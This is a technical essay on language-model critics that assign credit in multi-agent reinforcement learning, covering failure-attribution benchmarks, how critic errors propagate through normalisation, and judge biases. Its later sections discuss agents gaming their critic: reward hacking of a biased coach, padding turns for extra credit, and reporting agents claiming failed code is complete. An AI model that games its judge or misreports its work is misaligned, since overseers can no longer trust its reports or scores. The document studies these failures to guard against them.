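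DeepSeek-V4-Pro's low step scores seem to come partly from misnumbering steps, since across both sets combined it names the right agent slightly more often than Opus 5 does with the same prompt. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent without changing the text, the step accuracy of the older DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 19.8% to 45.2%. Deng and colleagues found that GLM-5.2, with the all-at-once prompt, named the exact step in 17.9% of runs but came within one step in 46.7%. So a model can apparently identify what went wrong and still give the wrong step number. LLM-MCA's critic, which fills in a table of credits, could make the same kind of mistake and credit the wrong action.

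A critic that gives each agent one credit for the whole episode only has to name the right agent, but one that scores every action, like MAPPA's coach, also has to find the right step. Coming close to the right step is less impressive when runs are short. Bakish and colleagues' system came within three steps of the label in 84% of algorithm-generated runs, but runs from CaptainAgent average only eight steps in a later collection, and a window of three steps either way can cover seven of them.

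Attribution has also become cheap. Guo and colleagues estimate that it costs about $1.90 for all 1,228 runs in their tests, and Su and colleagues estimate that a pass over the 184 Who&When runs costs $0.16.

### Planted errors

Hand-labelling is slow, and nobody can be sure that correcting the labelled step would have made the run succeed. *Who&When Pro* addresses both problems by planting the errors. The software takes a successful run, replays its beginning exactly, inserts an error, and lets the agents continue. *ReCast* (2026) adds that the benchmark keeps only the runs that then fail. It contains 12,326 such runs from 15 agent frameworks, including some with images and video.

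Accuracy is much higher here. Deng and colleagues report 80.3% for the step on 300 text runs and 85.4% for the agent on the 89 of those runs that the official rules count for this measure. The all-at-once prompt with the same model scored 69.7% and 67.4%. Guo and colleagues broke their results down by type of team, in percent:

| Team | All at once, agent | All at once, step | BLADE, agent | BLADE, step |
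|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One, a lead agent with specialists | 80.4 | 78.7 | 84.0 | 80.9 |
| DyLAN, a debate | 59.9 | 52.6 | 59.2 | 56.6 |
| MetaGPT, a pipeline | 46.9 | 54.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 |

In the pipeline, the all-at-once prompt found the right step more often than the right agent, even though the log records who acted at each step. In at least 7% of those runs, the model picked the decisive step but blamed the wrong agent or gave no usable name. BLADE avoids this by asking only for the step and then looking up the agent, and anyone who writes a critic's parser can do the same.

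Accuracy therefore depends heavily on the type of team, even when the failures are produced in the same way. Planted errors are probably also easier to find than natural ones. Everything before a planted error comes from a successful run, whereas a natural failure may contain several mistakes, and the decisive one may look no worse than the rest. With the all-at-once prompt, Qwen3.8-Max found 72.4% of the decisive steps in *Who&When Pro* and 12.1% in the hand-crafted set of Who&When.

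The logs also leaked which step was planted. In Magentic-One, the lead agent keeps a record of its instructions, and in 636 of 811 runs, Guo and colleagues noticed that the planted step was the only place where the log differed from this record. The debate and pipeline logs even marked the injected turns. Guo and colleagues removed the fields that revealed the planted steps before testing any method, and any other score on this benchmark depends on whether the testers also removed them.

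The labels are sounder than human guesses, but one continuation doesn't fully prove what caused a failure. If a team often fails from a certain point even without an error, some of the retained runs would have failed anyway.

### How far a blind guess gets

Position alone predicts some of the labels. Naagarajan and Streif tested three rules that don't use the content and always name the first, middle or last step. On the algorithm-generated set, naming the first step does best, with 15.9%. On the hand-crafted set, naming the last step does best, with 12%, which is above the original 8.8%. Using the better rule for each set would get 27 of the 184 runs right, or 14.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also got 14.7% with the all-at-once prompt in Deng and colleagues' tests.

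The newest systems score clearly above this level. Claude Opus 5 with influence graphs beats the positional rule by 39 points on the algorithm-generated set and by 17 on the hand-crafted one. Those margins are a better measure of its skill at finding steps than its raw scores of 55.2% and 29.3%. The agent scores need a similar baseline, such as always naming the agent that acts most often. If one agent takes half of all turns, that rule could be right in about half of the runs.

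Naagarajan and Streif also built their own set of failures, in which a single agent serves airline or shop customers. Always naming the last step was right in 67% to 96% of runs in three of the groups. In most of these failures, the agent did nothing harmful but stopped while the goal was still within reach, and the labelling rule counted the point where it gave up as the decisive step. They used replay to check whether any action had made the goal unreachable, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. On failures with a step confirmed this way, rules that pick a step by its position did little better than chance.

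A language model without such a labelling rule will get a low score even if it interprets the run correctly. The judge Mistral-Small-24B agreed with the labels in 41% of one group and 5% of another, and these figures rose to 85% and 31% after Naagarajan and Streif told it to count the point of giving up. A critic's prompt needs a similar rule for assigning blame. If the checker in a team approves broken code, somebody has to tell the critic whether to mark down the coder, who wrote the bug, or the checker, who could have sent it back. Correcting either one might have saved the run. Under Who&When's rule, the blame would go to the coder, but only because the coder acted first.

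### Do failures have a single cause?

The planner and coder example shows that a failure can have more than one culprit. If each agent is right half the time, both are wrong in a third of all failures. In those runs, correcting the code doesn't help, because the plan is still wrong. Correcting the plan helps only if the coder gets the code right on its second try, which happens half the time. Under the definition, then, the planner is blamed half the time and nobody is blamed otherwise. The coder is never blamed, although its code was wrong too. COMA's counterfactual credit is no better here, since it gives both agents zero. A critic that reads the log could mark both down, which is probably the most useful verdict for training, but a benchmark with one label per run has no way to reward it.

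Real logs have the same problem. Naagarajan and Streif report that in TRAIL, another collection of agent logs, 81% of 143 runs contain more than one marked error, with an average of four.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Tanjim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much experts disagree. Three specialists independently judged every step of 289 failed runs from CaptainAgent and Magentic-One, taking about 346 hours in total. Of the steps that at least one specialist blamed for the failure, all three blamed 16.2%, two blamed 27.8%, and only one blamed the remaining 56.1%. So when one specialist blamed a step, each of the other two also blamed it only about 48% of the time on average.

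Specialists sometimes disagree about which agent to blame without either being mistaken, because they have different ideas of how to do the task. One expects the team to search the web first and blames the agent that wrote code instead, while another finds the code acceptable and blames a later step.

In and colleagues therefore ran each model several times, ranked the steps by how often it blamed them, and compared that ranking with the experts'. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on the automatically built teams and 0.44 on the hand-crafted ones, while random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13. They conclude that the low scores on earlier benchmarks came from the assumption of a single cause, not from weak models.

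Experts do disagree, but the conclusion goes too far. The test changed the logs, the labels and the measure at once, and its measure gives partial credit where Who&When gives none. Models have since improved greatly on Who&When with the labels unchanged, so the models or the prompts must have caused some of the early poor results. Experts who blame different steps may still blame the same agent, and the published breakdown is by step. A critic that gives each agent a single credit could therefore be less affected by these disagreements than the 48% suggests.

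Their experiments suggest that combining different models can improve a critic. Three different models, asked once each, matched the experts better than one model asked three times. The combinations scored 0.48 to 0.50 on the hand-crafted teams, while the same models scored 0.37 to 0.44 alone.

Sometimes no agent is to blame for a failure. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, 12 of 100 failed runs of tool-using agents had causes outside the agent's behaviour. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang list unclear instructions, unreliable tests and broken environments as typical defects, and warn that treating these as agent errors in training corrupts the policy. A critic that must name a culprit for every failed run will blame an innocent agent in these cases, so its prompt should allow the answer "nobody".

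### Credit without a failure

All these benchmarks contain only failed runs, as do two smaller collections of 200 and 204 runs described in *CatchBench* (2026). But a critic also judges successes, which outnumber failures four to one for a team that solves 80% of its tasks. The scores above don't measure whether a language model would give zero credit to the idle checker in the planner and coder example. This may be harder than finding the agent to blame for a failure, because nothing visibly went wrong and an idle agent can still have written a fluent report.

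Naming a culprit is also much cruder than giving graded credit. Knowing that the coder caused the failure doesn't determine whether the planner deserves 0.2 or 0.8. *POIROT* (2026) comes somewhat closer to a critic's job with a benchmark called BLAME, built on a clinical rehabilitation team and a trading team. The model has to judge every agent faulty or not faulty, several agents can be at fault together, and an answer counts only if all the verdicts are right. Under this rule, a model that judged each agent correctly 90% of the time, independently, would get a team of six completely right in only 53% of cases. The verdicts are still yes or no rather than graded.

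The benchmarks also tell the model in advance that the team failed. A critic without access to the true result has to work this out first, and Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service runs show how hard that can be. Their Mistral judge called 99% of the runs failures. Even its stated confidence didn't separate failures from successes better than chance, because an agent that gives up can sign off as politely as one that has finished the job. (This was one mid-sized model with one prompt, and a stronger critic might do better.)

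However, a critic used in training often has more information, because training software can record every input and tool result, while Who&When logs leave out some of what the agents saw. Naagarajan and Streif note that the full record can change attribution scores. TraceElephant, a newer benchmark, supplies these fuller records. Su and colleagues' trained model named the right agent there in 70.8% of runs, compared with 56.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro names the right step more often there than on Who&When (32.0%), but the right agent less often. The two benchmarks use different runs, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the fuller record.

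Knowing the correct answer should help as well, because the model can look for the first message that departs from it. Scores with and without the answer therefore aren't comparable. Guo and colleagues withheld the answer, as did Bakish and colleagues. MAPPA's coach gets the answer only for the final action, so it judges every earlier action without it, much as the models in these tests do.

A critic also doesn't have to be right every time to be useful. Deng and colleagues fed their system's diagnoses into Trace2Skill, a program that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for an agent. Accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with Trace2Skill alone, even though the same system had picked the wrong step in nearly half of the Who&When runs. This is encouraging, but a wrong diagnosis does less harm in written advice than in training. Trace2Skill combines lessons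 from many runs, and the agent can ignore a bad one, whereas a judged credit changes the agent's weights directly. We also can't tell from an accuracy of 70% whether the mistakes are random or keep falling on the same agent.

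## How does a wrong verdict reach every agent's update?

A critic that blames the right agent 70% of the time may be making random errors, or it may be repeating the same error whenever the same situation comes up. Asking again often corrects random errors, and a long training run averages out many of the rest, but neither helps with repeated errors. Either kind of error about one agent can also change the other agents' updates, because training algorithms combine the scores of different agents.

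### Random errors and blind spots

Suppose each verdict is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The majority of five verdicts is then right with probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

Now suppose the critic is always right about 70% of episodes and always wrong about the other 30%. Its benchmark score is the same, but a majority vote over five or even five hundred verdicts per episode is still right only 70% of the time.

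Random errors do limited damage even if nobody corrects them. Say the critic approves a share h of good actions and a share f of bad ones. An action with true value r (1 if it was good, 0 if it was bad) receives an average credit of

f + (h − f) × r

The first term is the same for every action, so it acts as a baseline and cancels out. The second is the true value multiplied by h − f, which *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses to measure how far a checker is from random guessing. For a critic that is right 70% of the time about good and bad actions alike, h − f is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The average update points in the right direction but is 40% as large as it would be with a perfect critic. If the noise stays the same size, the agents need about 1 / 0.4² ≈ 6 times as many verdicts to learn with the same precision. Critics with the same accuracy can have different values of h − f. If 70% of actions are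 good, a critic that approves everything is also 70% accurate, but h and f are both 1, so the agents learn nothing from it.

Collecting six times as many verdicts may not be practical for a training run. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) trained a single agent, a simulated moon lander, on comparisons between its attempts. The final return was 262 with correct comparisons and 70 when Yu flipped 25% of them at random. When Yu flipped a similar share, but mostly comparisons between attempts of nearly equal quality, the return was 258. Yu then subtracted a learned prediction of each comparison in the run with random flips, which raised its return to 259. The prediction used only the two situations, not the actions taken in them, so subtracting it removed noise without changing the average update.

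Systematic errors can stall training or make it collapse, not just slow it down. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained single language models to add and subtract decimals, and built errors into an otherwise perfect checker. Moderate random errors only delayed learning. Rejecting right answers in a common format also only delayed it, because the model stopped using that format. But when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled below its normal level, and when the word was "python", accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these would happen.

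*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty checkers, reports that a model got worse when trained with judges that were at most 81% accurate and improved with judges that were at least 92% accurate. The weaker judges' errors were probably not random and balanced, because 81% accuracy should then have been enough for slow progress. These percentages are not comparable with the 70% for naming the right agent, which is a choice among several agents rather than a yes-or-no verdict.

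### What four queries can fix

Lin and colleagues tested how errors affect LCA, which trains a scorer on a language model's rankings. They took rankings from their hand-written rule and flipped some at random, leaving 70% or 80% correct, then trained scorers on either one or four rankings of each pair. Agents learned faster and earned higher returns with four rankings per pair than with one in all three tasks. The difference was largest in Two-Switch, where agents trained on single rankings with 70% accuracy failed. Four rankings per pair produced some useful policies at 70% accuracy, and at 80% the agents reached the best possible return.

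The improvement comes from fewer wrong rewards. With four independent rankings at 70% accuracy, the majority is right for 65% of pairs and wrong for 8%. The other 26% or so are split two against two, and LCA gives these a reward of zero. Compared with a single ranking, the share of pairs that reward the right move falls slightly, from 70% to 65%, but the share that reward the wrong move falls from 30% to 8%. At 80% accuracy, the share of wrong rewards falls from 20% to 3%.

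This remedy works best on random flips. Real models make some errors of this kind, since a second query fixed the larger Llama's slow learning in Two-Switch. But the hand-written rule in Victim-Rubble would send the clearing agent past nearby rubble on every query. This systematic error slowed training only slightly. Asking a different model makes more sense for systematic errors, and In and colleagues found that three models matched human experts better than one model asked three times.

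LCA also turns random errors into lasting ones. Its scorer doesn't change while the agents train, so any mistake left in it gives the same wrong reward in every episode, and the extra queries have to come before training starts. LLM-MCA queries its critic throughout training, so its random errors differ each time. Most tests of random error resemble LLM-MCA. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), for example, the training software drew new errors every time a programming problem came up, so the controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

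### One inflated score changes three updates

Many algorithms convert scores into advantages by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation. MAPPA, in which a coach scores every action, uses one average and one standard deviation for all the agents in a batch.

Suppose a planner, a coder and a checker each deserve a score of 0.6. If the critic scores them correctly, all three advantages are zero and no agent's policy changes. If it overrates the checker at 0.9, the average rises to 0.7 and the standard deviation rises from zero to 0.14.

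| | Planner | Coder | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Advantages | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores with one error | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Advantages | −0.71 | −0.71 | +1.41 |

The critic judged the planner and the coder correctly, but training makes their actions less likely. The size of the error doesn't affect the advantages. They would have been the same if the critic had given the checker 0.61, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the error.

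A single wrong score has little effect in a real batch. MAPPA's mathematics team produces at least 192 scores per batch (32 problems, two attempts at each, and three or more actions per attempt), so one score that is 0.3 too high raises the average by less than 0.002. But if the critic overrates the checker by 0.3 in every episode, and a third of the scores are the checker's, the average rises by 0.1, as in the table, however large the batch is.

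Even then, the planner's loss cancels out in a large batch. Every plan in the batch loses the same amount, and a constant shift doesn't change the average update, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't. (Each plan's own episode is part of the average, but this hardly matters in a large batch.) The checker's bonus cancels out too, as long as it doesn't depend on what the checker wrote.

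The shift can mislead the planner if the software normalises each episode separately and the plan affects the critic's mistake. Suppose the critic overrates the checker only after a long plan, perhaps because the checker's report then repeats more of the plan. The critic correctly scores the planner 0.6 in both cases, but after normalisation the planner gets −0.71 with a long plan and 0 with a short one. It learns to write short plans, although length made no difference to the result. With one average for a large batch, as in MAPPA, long and short plans would lose the same amount.

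### Normalising each agent separately

The simplest remedy is to compare each score only with the same agent's other scores. In the example, the planner's score is always 0.6, so its advantage is always zero and the mistake about the checker can't affect its update.

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, proposed this for a related problem with ordinary team rewards. Agents that act in different episodes, or with different frequency, can have different average rewards. Feng and colleagues show that, apart from a correction that is usually small, a shared average and standard deviation multiply an agent's mean squared update by

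(σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)²) / σ²

where μ_k and σ_k are the average and standard deviation of agent k's own rewards, and μ and σ are those of all agents together. With separate normalisation the factor is 1.

The same formula works for a critic's scores. Suppose the planner, coder and checker average 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, and each agent's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. The overall average is 0.7 and σ² is 0.03, so the checker's factor is (0.01 + 0.04) / 0.03 ≈ 1.7. Four fifths of this comes from the gap between the checker's average and the overall average, which doesn't show which of its reports were better. For the planner and the coder, the same kind of gap accounts for half of the factor. So even a constant bonus that cancels out on average adds a lot of noise.

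Averages were this far apart on MAPPA's data-science test, where the coach's average score at the best checkpoint was 7.24 out of 10 for the analyst, 5.28 for the modeler and 5.09 for the data engineer. The analyst may have deserved its higher score, but the noise is the same whether or not it did.

Feng and colleagues' agent teams scored 5.6% higher on mathematics and 15.2% higher on search tasks with separate normalisation than with ordinary GRPO, and most of the sudden spikes in update size disappeared. This is good evidence that separate normalisation works with team rewards, but the experiments did not directly test it with a critic.

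Normalising each agent's scores separately can amplify noise in the critic's judgements. Suppose the checker contributes nothing and its scores vary between 0.58 and 0.62 only because the critic is slightly inconsistent. Dividing by the checker's own small standard deviation turns these differences into full-sized advantages. It may be better to subtract each agent's own average but divide by the whole team's standard deviation. No normalisation helps when the critic overrates one of the checker's habits, because the error is then in the differences between the checker's own scores.

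### Adding up later scores

MAPPA doesn't normalise the coach's scores directly. According to Appendix E, Li and colleagues first add up the scores from each action onwards:

A_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

Here r_t is the coach's score for action t (between 0 and 1) minus a small penalty for drifting from the original model. There is no discounting, so a score five actions later counts in full. The appendix limits the sum to each agent's own actions, but the main text doesn't mention this limit and describes the formula as passing downstream rewards back to earlier actions.

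The difference matters when the coach makes a mistake downstream. Take two episodes in which the problem solver, the code executor and the verifier act once each and all deserve 0.6, but in the second episode the coach gives the verifier 0.9. Ignoring the small penalty, the advantages are:

| Scores added up | Episode | Solver | Executor | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own actions only | Correct | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
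| Own actions only | With error | −0.45 | −0.45 | +2.24 |
| All later actions | Correct | +0.88 | −0.29 | −1.46 |
| All later actions | With error | +1.46 | +0.29 | −0.88 |

If each agent adds up only its own scores, the mistake reaches the upstream agents only through the shared normalisation, and it lowers both episodes equally. If the sum includes everyone's later scores, the solver and the executor gain 0.59 in the episode with the mistake. They would lose just as much if the coach had underrated the verifier by 0.3. With this sum, a mistake that depends on the solver's draft would train the solver directly.

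Adding up everyone's later scores gives a good draft credit for helping the verifier, which is reasonable. But it also means the solver is again rewarded for its teammates' luck, which is part of the problem that individual credit was supposed to solve. Normalising each agent separately would remove the constant differences between the three columns, but not this effect.

Under either reading, an agent that can choose how many turns to take has a reason to take more, because the coach's scores are never negative and they add up across turns. The code executor may take up to five turns, the data engineer three, the modeler five and the analyst two. A single excellent action scored at 0.9 gets a total of 0.9, while the first of three mediocre actions scored at 0.5 each gets 1.5. Even a nearly useless extra turn scored at 0.1 raises the total.

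It isn't clear whether this happened. The larger model's code executor learned to use its tools more often, and running code gives it the chance to take another turn. But running code is also a good way to check a calculation, and the team's accuracy went up. Li and colleagues report the share of actions with tool calls and the length of responses, but not the number of turns, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

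A simple fix is to subtract a typical score from each action's score before adding them up, so that an extra turn raises the total only if it scores better than usual. Dividing the total by the number of turns is riskier. In the two-agent reasoning team described at the beginning, this favoured short exchanges and helped make one agent idle.

### Shared scorers, shared weights and teammates

LCA uses one scorer for all five pistons in Pistonball and another for both agents in Two-Switch. Sharing gives the scorer more examples of each situation, which reduces random errors, but any misunderstanding by the language model reaches every agent. If the model gets the physics of the ball wrong, all five pistons learn the same wrong move. Separate scorers wouldn't fix this if the same model ranked the pairs, but rankings from a second model might.

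Agents can also share their weights. Feng and colleagues' software can use one language model for every role, with different instructions, or a separate model for each. With shared weights, an update for the checker also changes the planner, even if the software carefully separated their scores. If the critic overrates the checker's long-winded style, the plans may become long-winded too. Li and colleagues gave every agent its own weights, partly so that improving one agent couldn't make another worse. Separate weights prevent this, but they need more memory, and the agents learn less from each other's experience.

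The last route is through what the agents learn from each other, not through the software. Suppose the critic wrongly marks down detailed plans. The planner starts writing vague ones, and the coder learns to ignore them. If the developers then correct the critic, detailed plans may still not return, because a coder that ignores the plan does no better with a good one. Even perfect counterfactual credit would now give the planner zero, so the team stays stuck in the habit although the current verdicts are correct.

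Zhang calls this kind of dependence agent coupling, and found that only seven of 42 credit assignment methods address it. The suggested test is to change a message, a role or a group of agents and observe the effect on the others. Developers could do this here by giving the coder some good plans written by another model, which would also make it useful for the coder to read plans again. Li and colleagues limit the size of each update, partly because instability in one agent can spread through a pipeline. This limit slows the damage and gives the developers more time to notice it, but doesn't correct the direction of the updates.

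### When most scores are the same

A critic can also fail by giving every attempt the same score. With GRPO, the agents then learn nothing from that task, even if the score is fair.

This is one reason why a more accurate judge doesn't always train a better model. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained single models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria and either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced the share of tied answers in all eight settings. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings also led to better test scores than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, even though they were less accurate in all four of its settings.

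The accuracy figures for ratings and true-or-false verdicts aren't directly comparable, because only ratings earn partial credit for being close. The training benefit of ratings is also modest. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would still win at least seven of eight comparisons about 7% of the time. With a weaker judge, ratings lost five of eight. Finer scores may also create differences that are only noise. If seven attempts tie and the critic wrongly gives the eighth 0.01 more, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65.

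A scale from 0 to 10 doesn't guarantee distinct scores, either. Yu asked two Gemini models to score 2,046 descriptions of moon landings, and about half of the pairs that should have been compared were tied. The stronger model gave 731 of the descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0. When the same models ranked the descriptions instead, they agreed with the true order in 64% and 66% of pairs, compared with 57% and 55% for scores (counting ties as half right). A critic for a team could rank several attempts by the same agent. Ranking the planner against the coder would be less useful, because the planner's training has to choose between plans.

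Zhang and colleagues found that when the judge assessed all criteria in one call instead of one at a time, ties increased in seven of eight settings and accuracy fell in seven of eight. LLM-MCA's critic might have the same problem because it scores several whole episodes in one call.

### A judge that passed the wrong test

Repeated queries and careful normalisation don't help if developers have tested the critic on the wrong episodes. Yu's main experiment with a language-model judge shows how this can happen even with a single agent.

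The lander had to come down on the left half of its pad, a requirement that the simulator's usual reward ignores. Every 20 steps, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ranked written descriptions of how several attempts continued from that point, and the lander learned only from these rankings. Before training, Yu tested the model on pairs of left and right landings, and it ranked the left landing higher in 98% of them. Yu then trained five landers from different random seeds, and all five crashed in every episode throughout training.

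An untrained lander almost never lands, so nearly all the early comparisons were between two crashes. The calibration had included no such pairs. The descriptions also left out the lander's speed and whether its legs were touching the ground, so the judge couldn't distinguish a near-landing from a high-speed impact.

Yu added this information and started again. The results below are averages over the last ten updates.

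| What the lander learned from | Landed | Crashed | On the left, if it didn't crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reward, without the requirement | 81% | 5% | 52% |
| Perfect comparisons, every 20 steps | 92% | 2% | 80% |
| Judge, first descriptions | 0% | 100% | – |
| Judge, fuller descriptions | 27% | 30% | 99% |

With the fuller descriptions, the agents did learn the new requirement from the judge, but most episodes still ended in a crash or ran out of time. The landing rate also varied so much across the five runs that its 95% interval is plus or minus 32 points.

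The judge's measured accuracy hardly changed between the two attempts. On pairs of crashes that clearly differed in quality, it rose from 74% to 78%. On nearly equal crashes, it stayed close to chance, at 53% in the second attempt. Yu thinks these near-ties explain most of the remaining gap. That seems to conflict with the earlier test, where errors between nearly equal attempts did almost no harm. Perhaps the earlier test left plenty of clear comparisons to learn from, while a lander that always crashes produces few. The judge's errors on similar crashes may also be systematic, unlike the flips in that test.

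A team of agents can run into the same problem. A critic that easily tells a working program from a broken one may be unable to tell which of two broken programs is closer to working, and an untrained team produces mostly broken ones. Developers should therefore calibrate the critic on episodes from the untrained team and check that the log contains what the critic needs to tell one failure from another. They should repeat the check as the team improves, because most comparisons will then be between two successes, which the failure attribution benchmarks don't cover.

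## Which biases does the critic have, and can agents learn to exploit them?

Language-model judges often overrate answers in their own style and polished accounts of failed work, and some also overrate long answers. When a single model trains against a biased judge, it can learn to earn reward by exploiting the bias while its real performance falls, which researchers call reward hacking. The main evidence on reward hacking in teams is weak and comes from one training run with MAPPA.

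### Which agent would a biased critic favour?

A biased critic's bonus does the most harm when an agent can change its behaviour to raise the bonus. The agent that writes the team's final report has the most room to do this, because it controls the report's length, style and stated confidence in the result. A coding agent has less room, because a failed test stays in the log however the agent describes it.

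Length is the best-known bias, but current judges differ a lot in how they respond to it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) audited 21 judges on a set of chat questions and found a length bias below 0.011 in all of them. The audit used one kind of comparison, so the result may not carry over to other tasks. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges clearly favoured answers padded with filler, Claude slightly favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral.

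The same judge can also behave differently in different languages. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) gave a small Qwen model pairs of answers in which one was a copy of the other with repeated sentences added. The model chose the padded copy in 3 of 40 comparisons in English and 10 of 40 in Hindi. KC also designed a version for agents, which pads a log with redundant steps, but reports no results from it. Developers could run that test on their own critic. A critic that failed it would favour agents that write long reports or take extra turns. MAPPA's larger mathematics team shows no sign of this. Its responses became shorter during training, although its coach also had instructions to enforce a length limit.

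Judges also tend to favour their own kind of writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even without knowing who had written it. Judges favoured answers from other models in their family by about as much. Showing judges which model wrote each answer made the bias about 8% smaller, so hiding this information does not remove the bias. A judge may also favour its own family because those answers are better, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews attempts to separate this explanation from bias.

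Writing style seems to explain much of judges' preference for their own output. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models judge selections from a shared list of story requirements, so the selections carried no writing style. The preference disappeared when the selections were unlabeled. When they were labeled, judges raised the scores of selections marked as their own and lowered those marked as another model's, whichever model had made them.

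In a mixed team, this bias would favour an agent from the critic's family. MAPPA's agents all start from the same model, so none has an initial advantage, but any of them could get higher scores by becoming more like the coach in style. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias grew with output length on health questions and programming problems, which again suggests that the agent that writes the most would benefit. The simplest precautions are to choose a critic from another family and to leave model names out of the log. None of these studies tested either precaution in a team.

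### Good reports of bad work

Suppose the coding agent's program fails its tests, but the reporting agent writes that the feature is complete. A critic that relies on this false report gives credit to the reporting agent, and perhaps to the coding agent as well.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes similar errors in a production system for reviewing code. One program reserved memory in a busy loop and never released it, so it would crash under sustained load. The judge rated its robustness 4 out of 5 and praised its conventional names, while a human expert rated it 1. Another program discarded every error without reporting it, and the judge praised this as defensive. The judge had identified the relevant code but misinterpreted its effect, so an instruction to read more carefully would probably not have helped.

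Wahi refined the grading instructions four times without improving agreement with the reference scores. Wahi then changed only the order of the judge's output, putting the reasons before the score, and exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9% on 54 code repositories. A language model tuned to match human experts produced the reference scores for 39 of those repositories. Any critic that returns an explanation can use this order with almost no extra work.

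*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) used software to revise a judge's instructions by comparing its verdicts with the true outcomes of customer-service runs. The judge passed 17.3% of failed runs with generic instructions and 11.5% with the revised ones. The difference is three runs and could easily be chance, and the judge was a small model with 7 billion parameters.

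Judges can also be too harsh. The Mistral judge, for example, failed almost every customer-service run. Developers therefore need to measure whether their own critic is too lenient or too harsh, using failed runs with good reports and successful runs with poor ones. The critic should also see test results and saved files, not just what the agents wrote about them.

### Did MAPPA's agents exploit their coach?

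Li and colleagues noticed that MAPPA's coach gave all three agents on the data-science team higher scores on regression tasks than on classification tasks. The team's success rate on classification tasks rose from 43.8% to 56.2% by step 44 and then fell back to 43.8%, while its success rate on regression tasks rose from 62.5% to 87.5% and stayed there. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to exploit the coach's preference.

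The table gives the percentages as numbers of attempts. The other rows show how many more points out of ten the coach gave on regression tasks than on classification tasks.

| | Start | Step 44 | Step 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification successes | 7 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Regression successes | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Score gap, data engineer | 1.15 | 1.40 | 1.67 |
| Score gap, modeler | 0.51 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
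| Score gap, analyst | 1.80 | 1.17 | 0.77 |
| Average score gap | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.15 |

Classification success fell by two attempts out of 16, in a single training run. If a team's chance of success stays at 50%, two tests of 16 attempts each will differ by two or more successes about 60% of the time. Li and colleagues chose step 44 because overall success peaked there, which makes a later fall likely even if the team doesn't change. Among the classification attempts that succeeded, average accuracy was 88.9% at both points.

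The coach's scores don't clearly support the suspicion either. Li and colleagues point out that the gap widened for the data engineer, but it narrowed by more for the analyst between the start and the end. The average over the three agents was the same at the end as at the start.

The team succeeded more often on regression tasks, so a fair coach would also have given higher scores there. The gap in scores therefore does not prove that the coach was biased. The difference in success rates grew from 19 to 44 percentage points over the run, while the average difference in scores stayed the same.

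Another problem with the proposed mechanism is that the agents couldn't choose their tasks. A bonus that every regression attempt receives, whatever the agents do, cancels out like a baseline. The agents could exploit the coach's preference only if it depended on something they control.

Even if the drift is real, it could have a cause other than exploitation. The coach may have been better at telling good work from bad on regression tasks, so that the agents learned more from those scores. Habits that suited regression could then have spread to classification, because each agent uses the same weights for both. That would still be a serious fault in the training.

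One remedy Li and colleagues propose, but have not tested, is to show the coach its own scoring history so that it could notice it has been scoring regression more than a point higher. The coach would also need the true success rates to judge whether the gap was fair. To remove only a constant difference between task types, the training software can subtract each type's average score without using a language model. Repeating the run several times with that subtraction would also test the original suspicion, because if classification still declined, the coach's higher scores for regression were not the cause.

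Li and colleagues used another defence in a real team by recording true success alongside the coach's scores, separately for each kind of task. Without that record, nobody would have seen a possible problem. They warn that in larger teams the coach's scores might rise while success stalls or declines, and they also recommend tracking behaviour such as response length and tool use.

### When training raises the bias

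Reward hacking is easier to study when researchers know the bias in advance. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judges that score answers against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. They write a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

Random noise in the scores averages out over many answers, so training optimizes the sum of true quality and bias. The model can raise its score by giving better answers or by giving answers whose scores are biased further upward. Wang and colleagues call it reward hacking when average bias rises while average true quality stays level or falls.

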